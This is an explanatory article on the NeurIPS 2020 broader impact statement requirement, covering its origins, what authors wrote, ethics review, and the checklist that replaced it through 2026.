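# The NeurIPS 2020 broader impact statement as a publication norm for risky research

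## What did NeurIPS require in 2020, and where did the idea come from?

The broader impact statement was a section on the possible good and bad effects of a paper's research on society. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences, required one in every submitted paper for the first time. A year later it replaced the separate statement with a checklist. NeurIPS also tried out an ethics review in 2020, in which reviewers with ethics expertise also read papers that raised an ethical concern.

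Machine learning researchers publish much of their work through conferences, so a submission rule at a large conference affects much of the field. According to *Report of NeurIPS 2020* (Lin and Wang, 2021), NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions that year and accepted 1,898. Volunteers select the papers. Under NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), each technical reviewer took four to six papers, an area chair oversaw about 20 papers and their reviewers, and a senior area chair supervised around seven area chairs. Four researchers served as program chairs, who ran the selection process and made the final decisions.

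Part of the interest in the statement comes from people concerned with dual-use research, which is intended to do good but could also be used to cause serious harm. For example, speech synthesis that restores a patient's voice can also imitate a stranger's. A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers disclose, withhold or discuss when they publish. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil-society groups, treated the NeurIPS statements as an example of such a norm. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Campbell, 2021) describes a workshop that the Partnership co-hosted at the 2020 conference, with panels on the statements and on publication norms. The NeurIPS requirement was a mild publication norm because it obliged researchers to discuss harms but did not require them to withhold anything.

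### The 2018 proposal

The closest precursor to the requirement is a March 2018 blog post that the NeurIPS organisers later recommended to authors. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote it with eleven co-authors for the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society.

The post, which Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues reissued in 2021 as *It's Time to Do Something*, complained that computing researchers promoted the benefits of their work and left out the harms, as if doctors reported what a treatment cured but not its side effects. It proposed that peer reviewers use their existing power to insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Since authors already described the positive impacts, what they had to add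 was almost entirely about the negative ones. They were to support each claimed impact with earlier research or reputable journalism, perhaps in a separate section near the end of the paper. Hecht and his co-authors urged individual reviewers to apply the rule to the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a conference to adopt it, and to cite the post as justification.

How much this demands depends on the meaning of "reasonable". Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to begin leniently and suggested, as a first test, that authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that had received significant media coverage. Any reviewer can apply that test without training in ethics. But journalists cover a harm only after somebody has suffered or predicted it, so a researcher who had found a wholly new means of misuse could pass the test without mentioning it. Hecht and colleagues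 treated the test as a stopgap and expected the field to write more formal guidelines, which would differ between subfields.

The proposal is more permissive than its tone suggests about papers that would do more harm than good. Authors should first describe technologies or policies that could offset the harm. If none would tip the balance, reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal, because taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them, but a conference should still publish the paper. Hecht and colleagues wanted departments to Count it against a candidate for a job or tenure if that person "continuously chooses to conduct anti-social research", as they already do with plagiarism. Reviewers would reject a paper for failing to discuss its risks. For example, they should turn down a paper that predicts illness from people's behavioural or social media data if it leaves out the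 risks to privacy and security and the risk of discrimination. Arguing that the benefits outweigh those risks would be advisable but optional.

The post answers four objections in advance, the most serious being that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology. Hecht and colleagues replied that researchers already face this uncertainty when they promise benefits, which are predictions too, and that many harms are foreseeable anyway, such as the threat of driverless cars to jobs, which was obvious years ahead. The first reply works well when researchers promise benefits, but has less force when they present a theorem and promise nothing. On the second, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, thought the downstream uses of AI research notoriously difficult to foresee, especially for foundational work, and the effects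 of those uses on society harder still, even for specialists.

Authors and reviewers might also disagree about which impacts are negative, or how to weigh a benefit against a different kind of harm. Hecht and his co-authors replied that agreement is mostly unnecessary for papers, because authors only have to list impacts. They said grant reviewers do need to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and should read the rule generously. They conceded that the rule could be unfair, since norms would take time to settle and some papers, quite possibly their own, would meanwhile bear an unfair share of the burden. They judged that burden small compared with the benefits. They also expected some authors to copy boilerplate from paper to paper, but held that even this would improve on a literature that almost never mentioned harm.

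Parts of the scheme were old. The US National Science Foundation already judges grant applications on "broader impacts" as well as intellectual merit, and the 2018 proposal would simply have its reviewers insist that applicants discuss negative impacts too. Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that funders' criteria emphasize public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to volunteer harms. Asking directly may not be enough. They cite a British trial in which a research council had nanoscientists list the risks of their projects, including risks to society. Most applicants wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, none addressed future effects on society, and in interviews they complained of a lack of guidance.

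Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, mainly examine harm to the people taking part. They also act before the research begins, whereas a conference receives finished work. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) allowed authors to submit work they had already posted as a preprint, a public version released before or without peer review. A rule at that stage can change how authors describe a risk more easily than it can change the project.

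### The 2020 rules

NeurIPS published its call for papers in February 2020. In *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, Ofer (2020) noted that two of its passages were new. The first required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The second allowed NeurIPS to reject papers on ethical grounds.

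The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit on the body of a submission, and authors could put it on the extra pages, before the references. The organisers seem to have changed their minds about whether reviewers should see it. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), they first planned to have statements only in the final, camera-ready papers, so that the statements could not reveal authors' identities to reviewers. NeurIPS (2020) later told authors in an FAQ to include the section in the version for review.

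Researchers whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could opt out by writing that a discussion of broader impact was not applicable. The organisers supplied a sentence for this purpose: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". They gave everyone else a template paragraph with blanks for a positive impact, a negative impact and the consequences of the system failing, which seems likely to encourage boilerplate. They also recommended a published example. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) counted 191 words in it, slightly more than the average statement turned out to have.

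The NeurIPS FAQ referred authors to the 2018 proposal and two unofficial guides for fuller advice. Hecht wrote one of the guides, which advised that reviewers should not judge submissions for their impacts, according to a quotation in a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues compiled the other, *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based in Oxford. They hoped that repeated practice at assessing impact would build the field's expertise in technology governance and its links with policymakers.

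The chairs gave a shorter explanation in their announcement, which Prunkl and colleagues quote. They cited the field's growing effect on society and wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial applications. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, suggested to VentureBeat that ethically questionable papers at the previous year's conferences might have prompted the rule, including one on an algorithm for generating comments that could spread misinformation. Prunkl and colleagues found the precise purpose unclear. The chairs might have wanted to raise awareness, anticipate harms or catch unethical papers, and without knowing which, nobody could tell whether the rule was working. Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat that norms for the statements were not yet well established and would take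 form over the next several conferences, but the requirement lasted for only one.

### Rejection on ethical grounds

NeurIPS stated in its FAQ that it would not reject a submission solely on the basis of the broader impact section. But in the call for papers, the program chairs reserved the right to reject a submission for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Their examples were work whose methods, data or uses create or worsen unfair bias, and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". In a December 2020 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern, compared the two passages and puzzled over them.

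Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers rated the statement as adequate, partly adequate or inadequate, and separately marked whether the submission raised ethical concerns. If a reviewer raised a concern and the area chair shared it, the paper went to ethics review. The reviewer's technical rating was supposed to stay independent of that concern. A paper could therefore be rejected for harmful work, but not for a weak statement alone. This is nearly the opposite of the 2018 proposal, under which reviewers would reject papers whose authors kept quiet about harm and accept harmful work if its authors were candid about it.

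It also gave authors an incentive to be vague about misuse, because a frank account gave reviewers grounds to flag the paper and a bland one carried little penalty. The criterion also fit dual-use research poorly, since such research has a good purpose by definition. The chairs offered "a primary purpose of harm" only as an example, so they could go further, but they had not told authors how far.

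NeurIPS rejected four papers because of ethical considerations in 2020, according to the program chairs' report on that year's reviewing, which Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) gave the same number at the time. Some later accounts mistakenly hold that the conference could not reject papers on ethical grounds that year. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), for example, wrote in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that this became possible only in 2021. The error may come from reading the FAQ's answer about the statement as an answer about ethics in general.

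### The ethics review pilot

NeurIPS appointed an ethics advisor, Iason Gabriel, and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy, fairness and the ethics of machine learning. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for reasons such as an undue risk of harm or improper use of data that might increase unfair bias. The ethics reviewers assessed only flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers, about one in 730 submissions, met both conditions.

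The original reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs were all involved in the decision to reject four of them. Seven more were accepted on the condition that the authors make specified changes, with the area chair checking the final version. Some of those authors had to revise their broader impact statement thoroughly and discuss risks and mitigations more clearly, and others had to make changes such as removing problematic datasets. The remaining two papers presumably went through without conditions. For the authors told to rewrite their statements, the FAQ's assurance no longer fully held, because once somebody had flagged a paper, a poor statement had to be fixed before the paper could be published.

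Flagged papers with weak technical reviews never reached an ethics reviewer, so the count of thirteen doesn't measure how many troubling papers NeurIPS received. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report removing this filter the following year in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*.

The program chairs considered the pilot a success and praised the quality of the ethics reviewers' assessments. But the blogger at Computational Complexity, which covers theoretical computer science, could not tell what criteria had decided the four rejections, and thought that enforcing professional ethics could easily become rejecting papers because reviewers dislike the questions or the results. The program committee of SIGCOMM, an ACM networking conference, had faced this difficulty in 2015, when it debated a study of internet censorship that had collected data through thousands of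 people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. The committee eventually published the paper with a statement about the controversy at the top. Prunkl and colleagues concluded from the case that ethical oversight by peers can falter when a field has not agreed on its norms.

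## What did authors write in their statements?

Most authors wrote one short paragraph. NeurIPS published the statements with the accepted papers, and Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 of them. The average statement had 169 words in about seven sentences. The median was 138 words, because a few very long statements raised the average. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words.

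These figures exclude the four fifths of submissions that NeurIPS rejected. The program chairs, quoted in Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), said that 9% of submissions had no broader impact section and most had one of about 100 words. The published statements therefore seem to have been somewhat longer than the submitted ones. Perhaps more careful authors were more likely to have their papers accepted, or perhaps authors added to their statements after acceptance.

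### Opting out

Ashurst and colleagues also counted how many authors had declined the task. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they read the 361 shorter statements. Many were plain refusals, but 74 were hard to classify. Some authors implied that the section did not apply to them but then mentioned real-world applications, and one statement mentioned that the method "brings risk" without explaining the risk. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185, or 10% of all papers. These judgement calls make little difference, since the share would have been 7% with none of the ambiguous statements counted and 11% with all of them.

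The 60-word cut-off probably matters more. Authors who used 80 words to say that their theorem has no societal consequences count as having written a statement, so the 10% is best understood as the share of authors who declined briefly. The share who wrote nothing of substance about society is probably higher, since some authors discussed only the effects on their own technical field.

Opt-outs and length both depended heavily on the subject of the paper. The two subject areas with the highest opt-out rates and the two with the lowest were:

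| Primary subject area | Accepted papers | Opt-outs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Three quarters of the theorists wrote something, even though NeurIPS had told people doing very theoretical work that they didn't have to. Ashurst and colleagues took this as a sign that the requirement had made people reflect. Caution would explain it equally well, because reviewers rated the statements and a paragraph takes little effort to write.

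Authors' employers and locations made less difference to the opt-out rate. It was 11% for papers written entirely by academics and 7% for those written entirely in industry, though the industry figure is based on only eight opt-outs. Statement length varied more between countries. Statements averaged 182 words for papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 for papers written entirely in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that the gap might reflect American companies' own ethics codes or the difficulty of writing in a second language.

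Two thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution, 13% had an author at Google, and only three papers had an author in Africa. The statements therefore reflect a fairly narrow group of researchers' views on how their work affects other people.

Among applied papers, statements averaged 265 words in the 12 on health and 340 in the 35 on natural language processing, or 223 without the GPT-3 paper. Statements in the 96 papers on computer vision averaged only 166 words, although the field includes face recognition and other techniques useful for surveillance. Ashurst and colleagues cautioned that a statement's length does not indicate its content or quality.

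### The effects that authors named

To learn what authors had in mind, Nanayakkara and her co-authors, all at Northwestern University, put the statements in random order and coded 300 of them by hand. They used thematic analysis, in which researchers note recurring ideas in a set of texts, group them into themes and label each text with the themes it contains. A statement could have several themes.

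Efficiency was the most common area of impact, appearing in 30% of the statements. Bias followed at 24%, robustness at 21% and privacy at 19%. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its output) each appeared in 10%, and labour and the media in about 6% each. With a random sample of 300, each of the larger shares could be off by about five percentage points, so the order of bias, robustness and privacy is uncertain.

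Machine learning researchers already try to improve efficiency and robustness and often report them in their results, so authors who mentioned them didn't have to consider much beyond their own experiments. Bias and privacy concern the public, but both had been in the news for years and so would have passed the media-coverage test in the 2018 proposal. Even so, few authors mentioned jobs, the proposal's example of a foreseeable harm.

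Ashurst and colleagues counted words across all 1,898 statements and found much the same concerns. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, "bias" or "biases" 641 times, and "safety" 202 times. They saw some value in this pattern, because knowing which issues researchers readily recognize also helps identify the ones they neglect.

For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read the statements in 35 preprints of accepted papers that autumn, before the conference. Authors often took "benefits" to mean benefits to the companies or governments that would use a system, and "harm" to mean a disaster or an obstacle to deployment. They seldom considered harm to individuals, especially people in disadvantaged groups.

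One quoted sentence describes the work as "academic in nature" and free of foreseeable risks to defence, security "and other sensitive fields". Boyarskaya and colleagues attribute this sentence to three papers, which suggests that some authors were already copying boilerplate in the first year.

Boyarskaya and colleagues also admired some statements. Some authors separated the effects on other researchers, engineers and society. Others admitted that they could not foresee the effects of theoretical work, or considered whether a proposed safeguard might itself fail. One pair of authors worried about the crowd workers who review and label data by hand. Because the study does not include counts of these habits, and some authors may have revised their statements before final publication, it is more useful as a catalogue of good and bad habits than as evidence of how common they were.

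### Benefits and harms

As a rough test of the balance between benefits and harms, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms listed in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", not counting negated words. It also contained 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". About 90% of statements had at least one positive word and 80% at least one negative word.

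Ashurst and colleagues called the counts a crude proxy. Authors who write that their method could be used in hospitals presumably mean this as a benefit, but the sentence may contain no synonym of "positive". "Positive" and "negative" also have technical meanings in machine learning, as in "false positive" and "negative example". And an empty sentence acknowledging "positive and negative impacts" is counted on both sides, while a careful paragraph about wrongful arrests might not be counted at all. The counts therefore don't show that 80% of authors discussed a harm.

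Nanayakkara and colleagues coded statements by hand and found that some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any. Some praised their work at length and added a brief caveat at the end. Others described only technical benefits, such as a faster algorithm, without explaining how these would benefit society.

One preprint on learning from unlabelled videos stated that the positive impact of such foundational research "far outweighs" risks further downstream. Another acknowledged that its method might confuse engineers if it failed, but stated that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Boyarskaya and colleagues objected to the certainty of such claims. They also complained that authors treated the adoption of a technology as a benefit in itself, so that a statement could become a sales pitch.

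Some of the imbalance may come from confusion about the task. Ashurst and colleagues suspected that authors had mixed up the new section with the broader impact sections of grant applications, which focus on benefits. Authors also interpreted the instructions differently, so two authors with the same worries could write very different statements. Some considered only effects that their paper would newly introduce, and others considered only immediate effects, such as those within the next six months. Some wrote about reproducibility, and others went through the prompts in the NeurIPS template one by one.

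Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked for proposals to prevent the harms that authors had named, and any indication of who should act. Boyarskaya and colleagues noticed that authors tended to pass this responsibility to later engineers and users. Proposals seem to have remained uncommon even after NeurIPS began asking for them. Liu and colleagues found that 11% of a sample of 231 statements from 2021 proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2% reported having put one into practice.

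### How much effort authors made

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an anonymous survey of researchers about the requirement. Abuhamad and Rheault, who both worked at the Montreal company Element AI, circulated the questionnaire through email lists, Slack channels and social media. They had 50 replies when they wrote up the results, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions, so the sample is tiny. It was also self-selected, and people with strong opinions about the requirement were probably the most likely to answer.

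The great majority of respondents finished their statement in under two hours, and slightly fewer than half needed less than an hour. Two hours is enough to write 169 words, but short for investigating how other people might use a new method. Almost half said the task was not challenging. Among those who found it hard, theorists complained that their work was so far from any application that they could only speculate.

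About 84% of the submitters wrote the statement with their co-authors alone. The other 16%, apparently six people, used other approaches, such as seeking or accepting help. Ashurst and colleagues later cited this figure as a sign that statements might encourage researchers to work with people outside their field, but six people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the helpers may have worked in the same field. Abuhamad and Rheault also noticed that submitters who had sought help seemed to have fewer rejections, but doubted that their sample was large enough to support a conclusion.

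In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, more than three quarters of the submitters believed that their statements had played no part in NeurIPS's decisions, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate. Yet 43% were confident or very confident that theirs met the requirement, which would make sense if many authors assumed that almost anything would pass. Asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples of statements, and guidelines were the next most popular request.

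Of the respondents, 56% thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement and 44% thought it was the right way. Theorists split similarly. One supporter said the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Some opponents made fun of the task ("If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote), and others felt unqualified for it.

### Misuse

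Authors seem to have written little about deliberate misuse. Ashurst and colleagues counted 113 occurrences of the word "malicious" across 1,898 statements, so it appeared in at most 6% of them. "Surveillance" occurred 79 times. Some authors will have described misuse in other words, so these counts miss some cases. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors repeatedly blamed possible harm on malicious users, but did not report how common this was. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of statements in the 2021 sample mentioned adversarial, malicious or nefarious users, though by then NeurIPS was asking specifically about negative effects.

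Authors who did raise misuse often said too little about it. One preprint on image classification states that whether the work does good or harm "really depends on the motivation of the users". This is true, but it is equally true of a spreadsheet program or a method for designing toxins. A reader worried about dual-use research would want to know what the paper lets a malicious person do that was impossible or expensive before, how much skill it would take and what might prevent it.

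Boyarskaya and colleagues criticized such statements for blaming users or engineers while ignoring features of the technology that make misuse easy. They also criticized authors who assumed that work on preventing attacks must be beneficial. For example, a paper on a new way to fool image classifiers called its study "crucial" because it revealed a weakness. Revealing a weakness can help people repair it but can also help attackers, and a misuse statement ought to weigh the two.

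The published statements are an especially poor guide to the papers that worried reviewers most. They don't include statements from the four papers NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds, and in some of the seven papers it accepted conditionally, the statement partly reflects what ethics reviewers wanted.

It is also unknown whether the riskiest papers had statements that discussed misuse. To find out, somebody would have to assess each paper's risks independently and compare the result with its statement. The four groups of researchers studied the statements or surveyed their authors, but none made this comparison. When a statement doesn't mention misuse, the authors may have missed a risk, noticed one and left it out, or correctly judged that there was none.

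### Comparisons with other years

The requirement applied to every paper, so there was no comparison group of 2020 authors without it. The closest baseline is a study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). They annotated 100 highly cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and found that hardly any discussed possible negative impacts. Highly cited papers are unusual, and half of these were more than a decade old by 2020. But the contrast is so great that the requirement almost certainly led researchers to write more about harm than they otherwise would have.

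It is much harder to tell whether the requirement changed what authors chose to study. Abuhamad and Rheault asked people how they had written their statements and what they thought of the rule, and reported nothing about anyone dropping or altering a project. To detect such a change, researchers would need to follow the same authors over several years, or compare them with similar authors who submitted to conferences without the rule.

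Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, roughly estimated how much ethical and societal content appears across the whole field. They based their definition of such content partly on Ashurst and colleagues' work. They trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labeled sentences and applied it to about 102,000 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. The main research question concerned a societal issue in 12% of the papers. The amount of societal content fluctuated over the decade without a clear trend.

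Markus and colleagues analysed only abstracts, introductions and conclusions, not separate impact sections, so they could measure only whether concern about society spread to these other parts of papers after 2020. They saw no sustained rise. This is weak evidence about NeurIPS because most of the papers were unrelated to the conference and would have masked a modest change among its authors.

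## What replaced the statement, and what did other conferences do?

In March 2021 the NeurIPS 2021 program chairs announced that authors would no longer have to write a separate section on broader impact. Authors would instead answer a list of questions about reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact at the end of their submission (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). The template that NeurIPS (2021) gave authors contained one question on societal impact: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and they no longer had to write about benefits.

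The chairs had read the previous year's author survey and followed the 2020 workshop on broader impacts. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance, but also more freedom in how they discussed impact. They also hoped authors would start thinking about impact sooner, so they built the checklist into the paper template. They wanted to place "minimal burden on authors", who could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection.

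Beygelzimer and colleagues also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. This weakened the 2020 incentive to be vague about misuse but did not remove it, because the chairs could still reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

The page limit probably discouraged authors from discussing impact. The 2020 statement had not counted toward the limit, but any discussion of impact now did. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to prioritize societal impacts in the extra space. But authors could use it for another experiment instead, which many must have thought more likely to get their paper accepted.

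NeurIPS also published ethics guidelines for the first time. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that reviewers in 2020 had judged papers without any public account of what counted as an ethical problem. A committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars wrote the new guidelines, starting from those the 2020 ethics reviewers had used. The guidelines covered both the effects of research on society, including whether a method directly facilitates injury, and research practice, such as the handling of personal data.

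### Fewer papers discussed impact

Liu and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021, including their appendices, for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact". They found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of accepted papers had included a statement that did more than opt out. The 2021 discussions in the main text were also slightly shorter, with a median of 113 words, compared with the researchers' figure of 136 for the 2020 statements. In 29% of the 768 papers, authors put at least some of the discussion in an appendix, where space was unlimited.

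The search could have missed papers that discussed impact in different terms. Liu and colleagues checked a dozen of the 1,566 excluded papers, and none discussed impact. With a sample that small, up to about a fifth of the excluded papers could still have done so. Even then, fewer than half of the 2021 papers would have discussed impact, so there would still be a drop.

The cause of the drop in statements is harder to identify, because NeurIPS simultaneously made the discussion voluntary, abolished the separate section and started counting the text toward the page limit. Some of the missing statements were little loss, since much of the 2020 text was perfunctory. If the only authors who kept writing about impacts were those with something to say, the remaining discussions should have been noticeably better.

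The 231 discussions that Liu and colleagues read closely show little sign of that. Although NeurIPS now asked about negative impacts, 36% of the discussions covered positive ones, and a few covered nothing else. In 8%, authors wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. Some argued that their paper raised no problems beyond those of its whole subfield, and others left the problems to practitioners or future research. Authors who considered misuse often gave the same few examples, mainly fake media and surveillance, though one paper mentioned biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues noted that these harms differ greatly in severity.

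### The 2021 ethics review

NeurIPS expanded ethics review as it relaxed the writing requirement. Bengio and colleagues recruited 105 ethics reviewers, up from 22 for the 2020 pilot. To flag a paper, a technical reviewer ticked a box on the review form and chose one or more areas of concern from a list. An algorithm then assigned the paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise, who joined the reviewers' discussion. Authors could read and reply to the ethics reviewers' comments. The area chair usually considered these comments alongside the technical reviews, but the most serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and program chairs.

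Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The organisers no longer excluded papers with poor technical reviews from the process, because they meant it to be "educational, not prohibitive". They accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight met the conditions. They rejected another on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final-version deadline.

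Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers, and found that 67% recommended adding material and 6% recommended removing some. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, while 27% asked for steps to reduce harm. One of the few requests for removal was to take out an example of an attack. Authors responded to 56 of the reviews and agreed to at least some of the suggestions whenever there were any. These authors may have been unusually cooperative, because nearly all the reviews of rejected papers remained private.

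In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer said the problem affected a whole subfield. One reviewer acknowledged that people could misuse a paper's method for generating images, but saw no reason to reject the paper because the concern wasn't particular to that method. This is fair to the authors, who did not create the problem. But many small improvements can make a line of research dangerous, and a reviewer who reasons this way would approve each of them.

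Ethics reviewers often disagreed. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35%, both found one in 39%, and they split over the remaining 26%. These shares are calculated from percentages that Bengio and colleagues published. Some of the papers without an ethical issue were flagged because a technical reviewer disliked something else about them, such as badly presented results. The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, but this doesn't show that ethical concerns led to the rejections, since some flagged papers also had weak technical reviews.

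### How reliably reviewers flagged papers

An experiment on the technical reviews also showed that reviewers raised flags inconsistently. NeurIPS gave each of 882 submissions from 2021 to two independent committees. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common.

If the committees had flagged papers at random, each of the 23 papers on the first list would have had a 22 in 882 chance of being on the second, for an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers. An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about one time in seven.

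Decisions about acceptance were also inconsistent, though less so. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the two committees disagreed on acceptance for 23% of the papers, and that rerunning the review process would change about half of the list of accepted papers. By the same measure, a rerun would have changed more than 85% of the list of flagged papers. Some inconsistency is inevitable when a judgement is so rare, and an overlap of three papers is too small for a precise estimate, but a paper's chance of reaching ethics review clearly depended heavily on who read it.

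The organisers knew that reviewers were failing to flag some papers that needed ethics review. Late in the process they searched the submissions for datasets that their creators had withdrawn, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, and found more. The search worked for familiar problems with recognizable names. None of the topics they reported searching for involved weapons, biology or cyberattacks, so a paper on a new route to one of those harms would still have needed an alert technical reviewer to flag it.

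Reviewers did raise concerns about misuse, flagging 52 papers for inappropriate potential applications and impact, more than for any other area, and 51 for privacy and security. The organisers also listed the disclosure of security flaws among the common problems. Some authors had attacked systems in public use without adequately informing the organisation responsible before publication. In such cases, warning the people who can fix the flaw is much more useful than writing a paragraph about societal impact.

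### The Code of Ethics and the figures for 2022 and 2023

NeurIPS released a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022 and a final version in 2023. The ethics review chairs' accounts of those two years give different totals for 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. NeurIPS (2023) gave the 2022 totals as 362 and 112 in its report on the 2023 ethics review. It labelled its figures preliminary but did not explain the change. The table lists the later figure for 2022 first.

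| Track and year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track, 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| Main track, 2022 | 10,411 | 362 or 419 | 3.5% or 4.0% |
| Main track, 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |
| Datasets track, 2022 | 447 | 112 or 81 | 25% or 18% |
| Datasets track, 2023 | 976 | 107 | 11% |

The 2023 chairs were pleased that reviewers had flagged fewer dataset papers than the year before, although submissions had more than doubled. They took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But if the earlier count of 81 is right, the number of flagged papers rose. The share of submissions flagged fell either way, but that could also mean reviewers had become less inclined to flag papers.

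Many flags were still mistaken or unexplained in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues had to read 115 main-track papers because reviewers had flagged them without choosing an area, and they found no apparent ethical issue in 103. In the datasets track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue. The chairs considered four of the other 31 serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but left the decision to the people running that track.

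In 2023, main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern for each paper they flagged. They flagged 76 papers for inappropriate potential applications and impact, up from 47 in 2022, and 122 for discrimination and bias, also up from 47. Part of the increase must come from the change to the form, because in 2022 reviewers had named no area for 80 papers and had chosen "I don't know" for 38. The percentages NeurIPS printed beside the 2023 counts are slightly too high, apparently because they were calculated from the 362 papers flagged in 2022 instead of the 395 flagged in 2023.

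The 76 papers were about 0.6% of that year's main-track submissions. The category is much wider than dual-use research and includes concerns such as human rights, so reviewers probably sent even fewer papers to ethics review for risk of serious misuse.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist ever since. NeurIPS (2025) repeated in its author FAQ that papers do not need a section called "broader impacts", but authors should still consider negative impacts and must fit any discussion within the page limit. The rule was the same in 2026.

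The questions have changed more. In the 2026 template, NeurIPS (2026) again asks about benefits as well as harms, specifically whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed". Authors who answer "no" or "n/a" must explain why, and they should consider harm from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse.

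The template also settles how far ahead authors have to look, a question that troubled theorists in 2020. Authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application. Somebody who improves image generators might mention fake images used for disinformation, but somebody who develops a general method for training neural networks does not need to. This spares theorists a lot of speculation, but it also excuses researchers who develop general methods from discussing misuse, even if those methods later make many dangerous systems cheaper to build.

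NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that omit the checklist, which means it turns them down without sending them to reviewers. Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. In 2021, authors could choose whether to include the checklist in their accepted papers, but NeurIPS now publishes it with every accepted paper.

Authors may find the checklist hard to complete carefully. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial in which NeurIPS authors could have a language model check their answers before submitting. The model typically gave four to six specific comments on each of 15 questions. In a survey afterwards, 35 authors described particular changes they had made to their submissions. Of the 52 who reported problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 thought the model was too strict.

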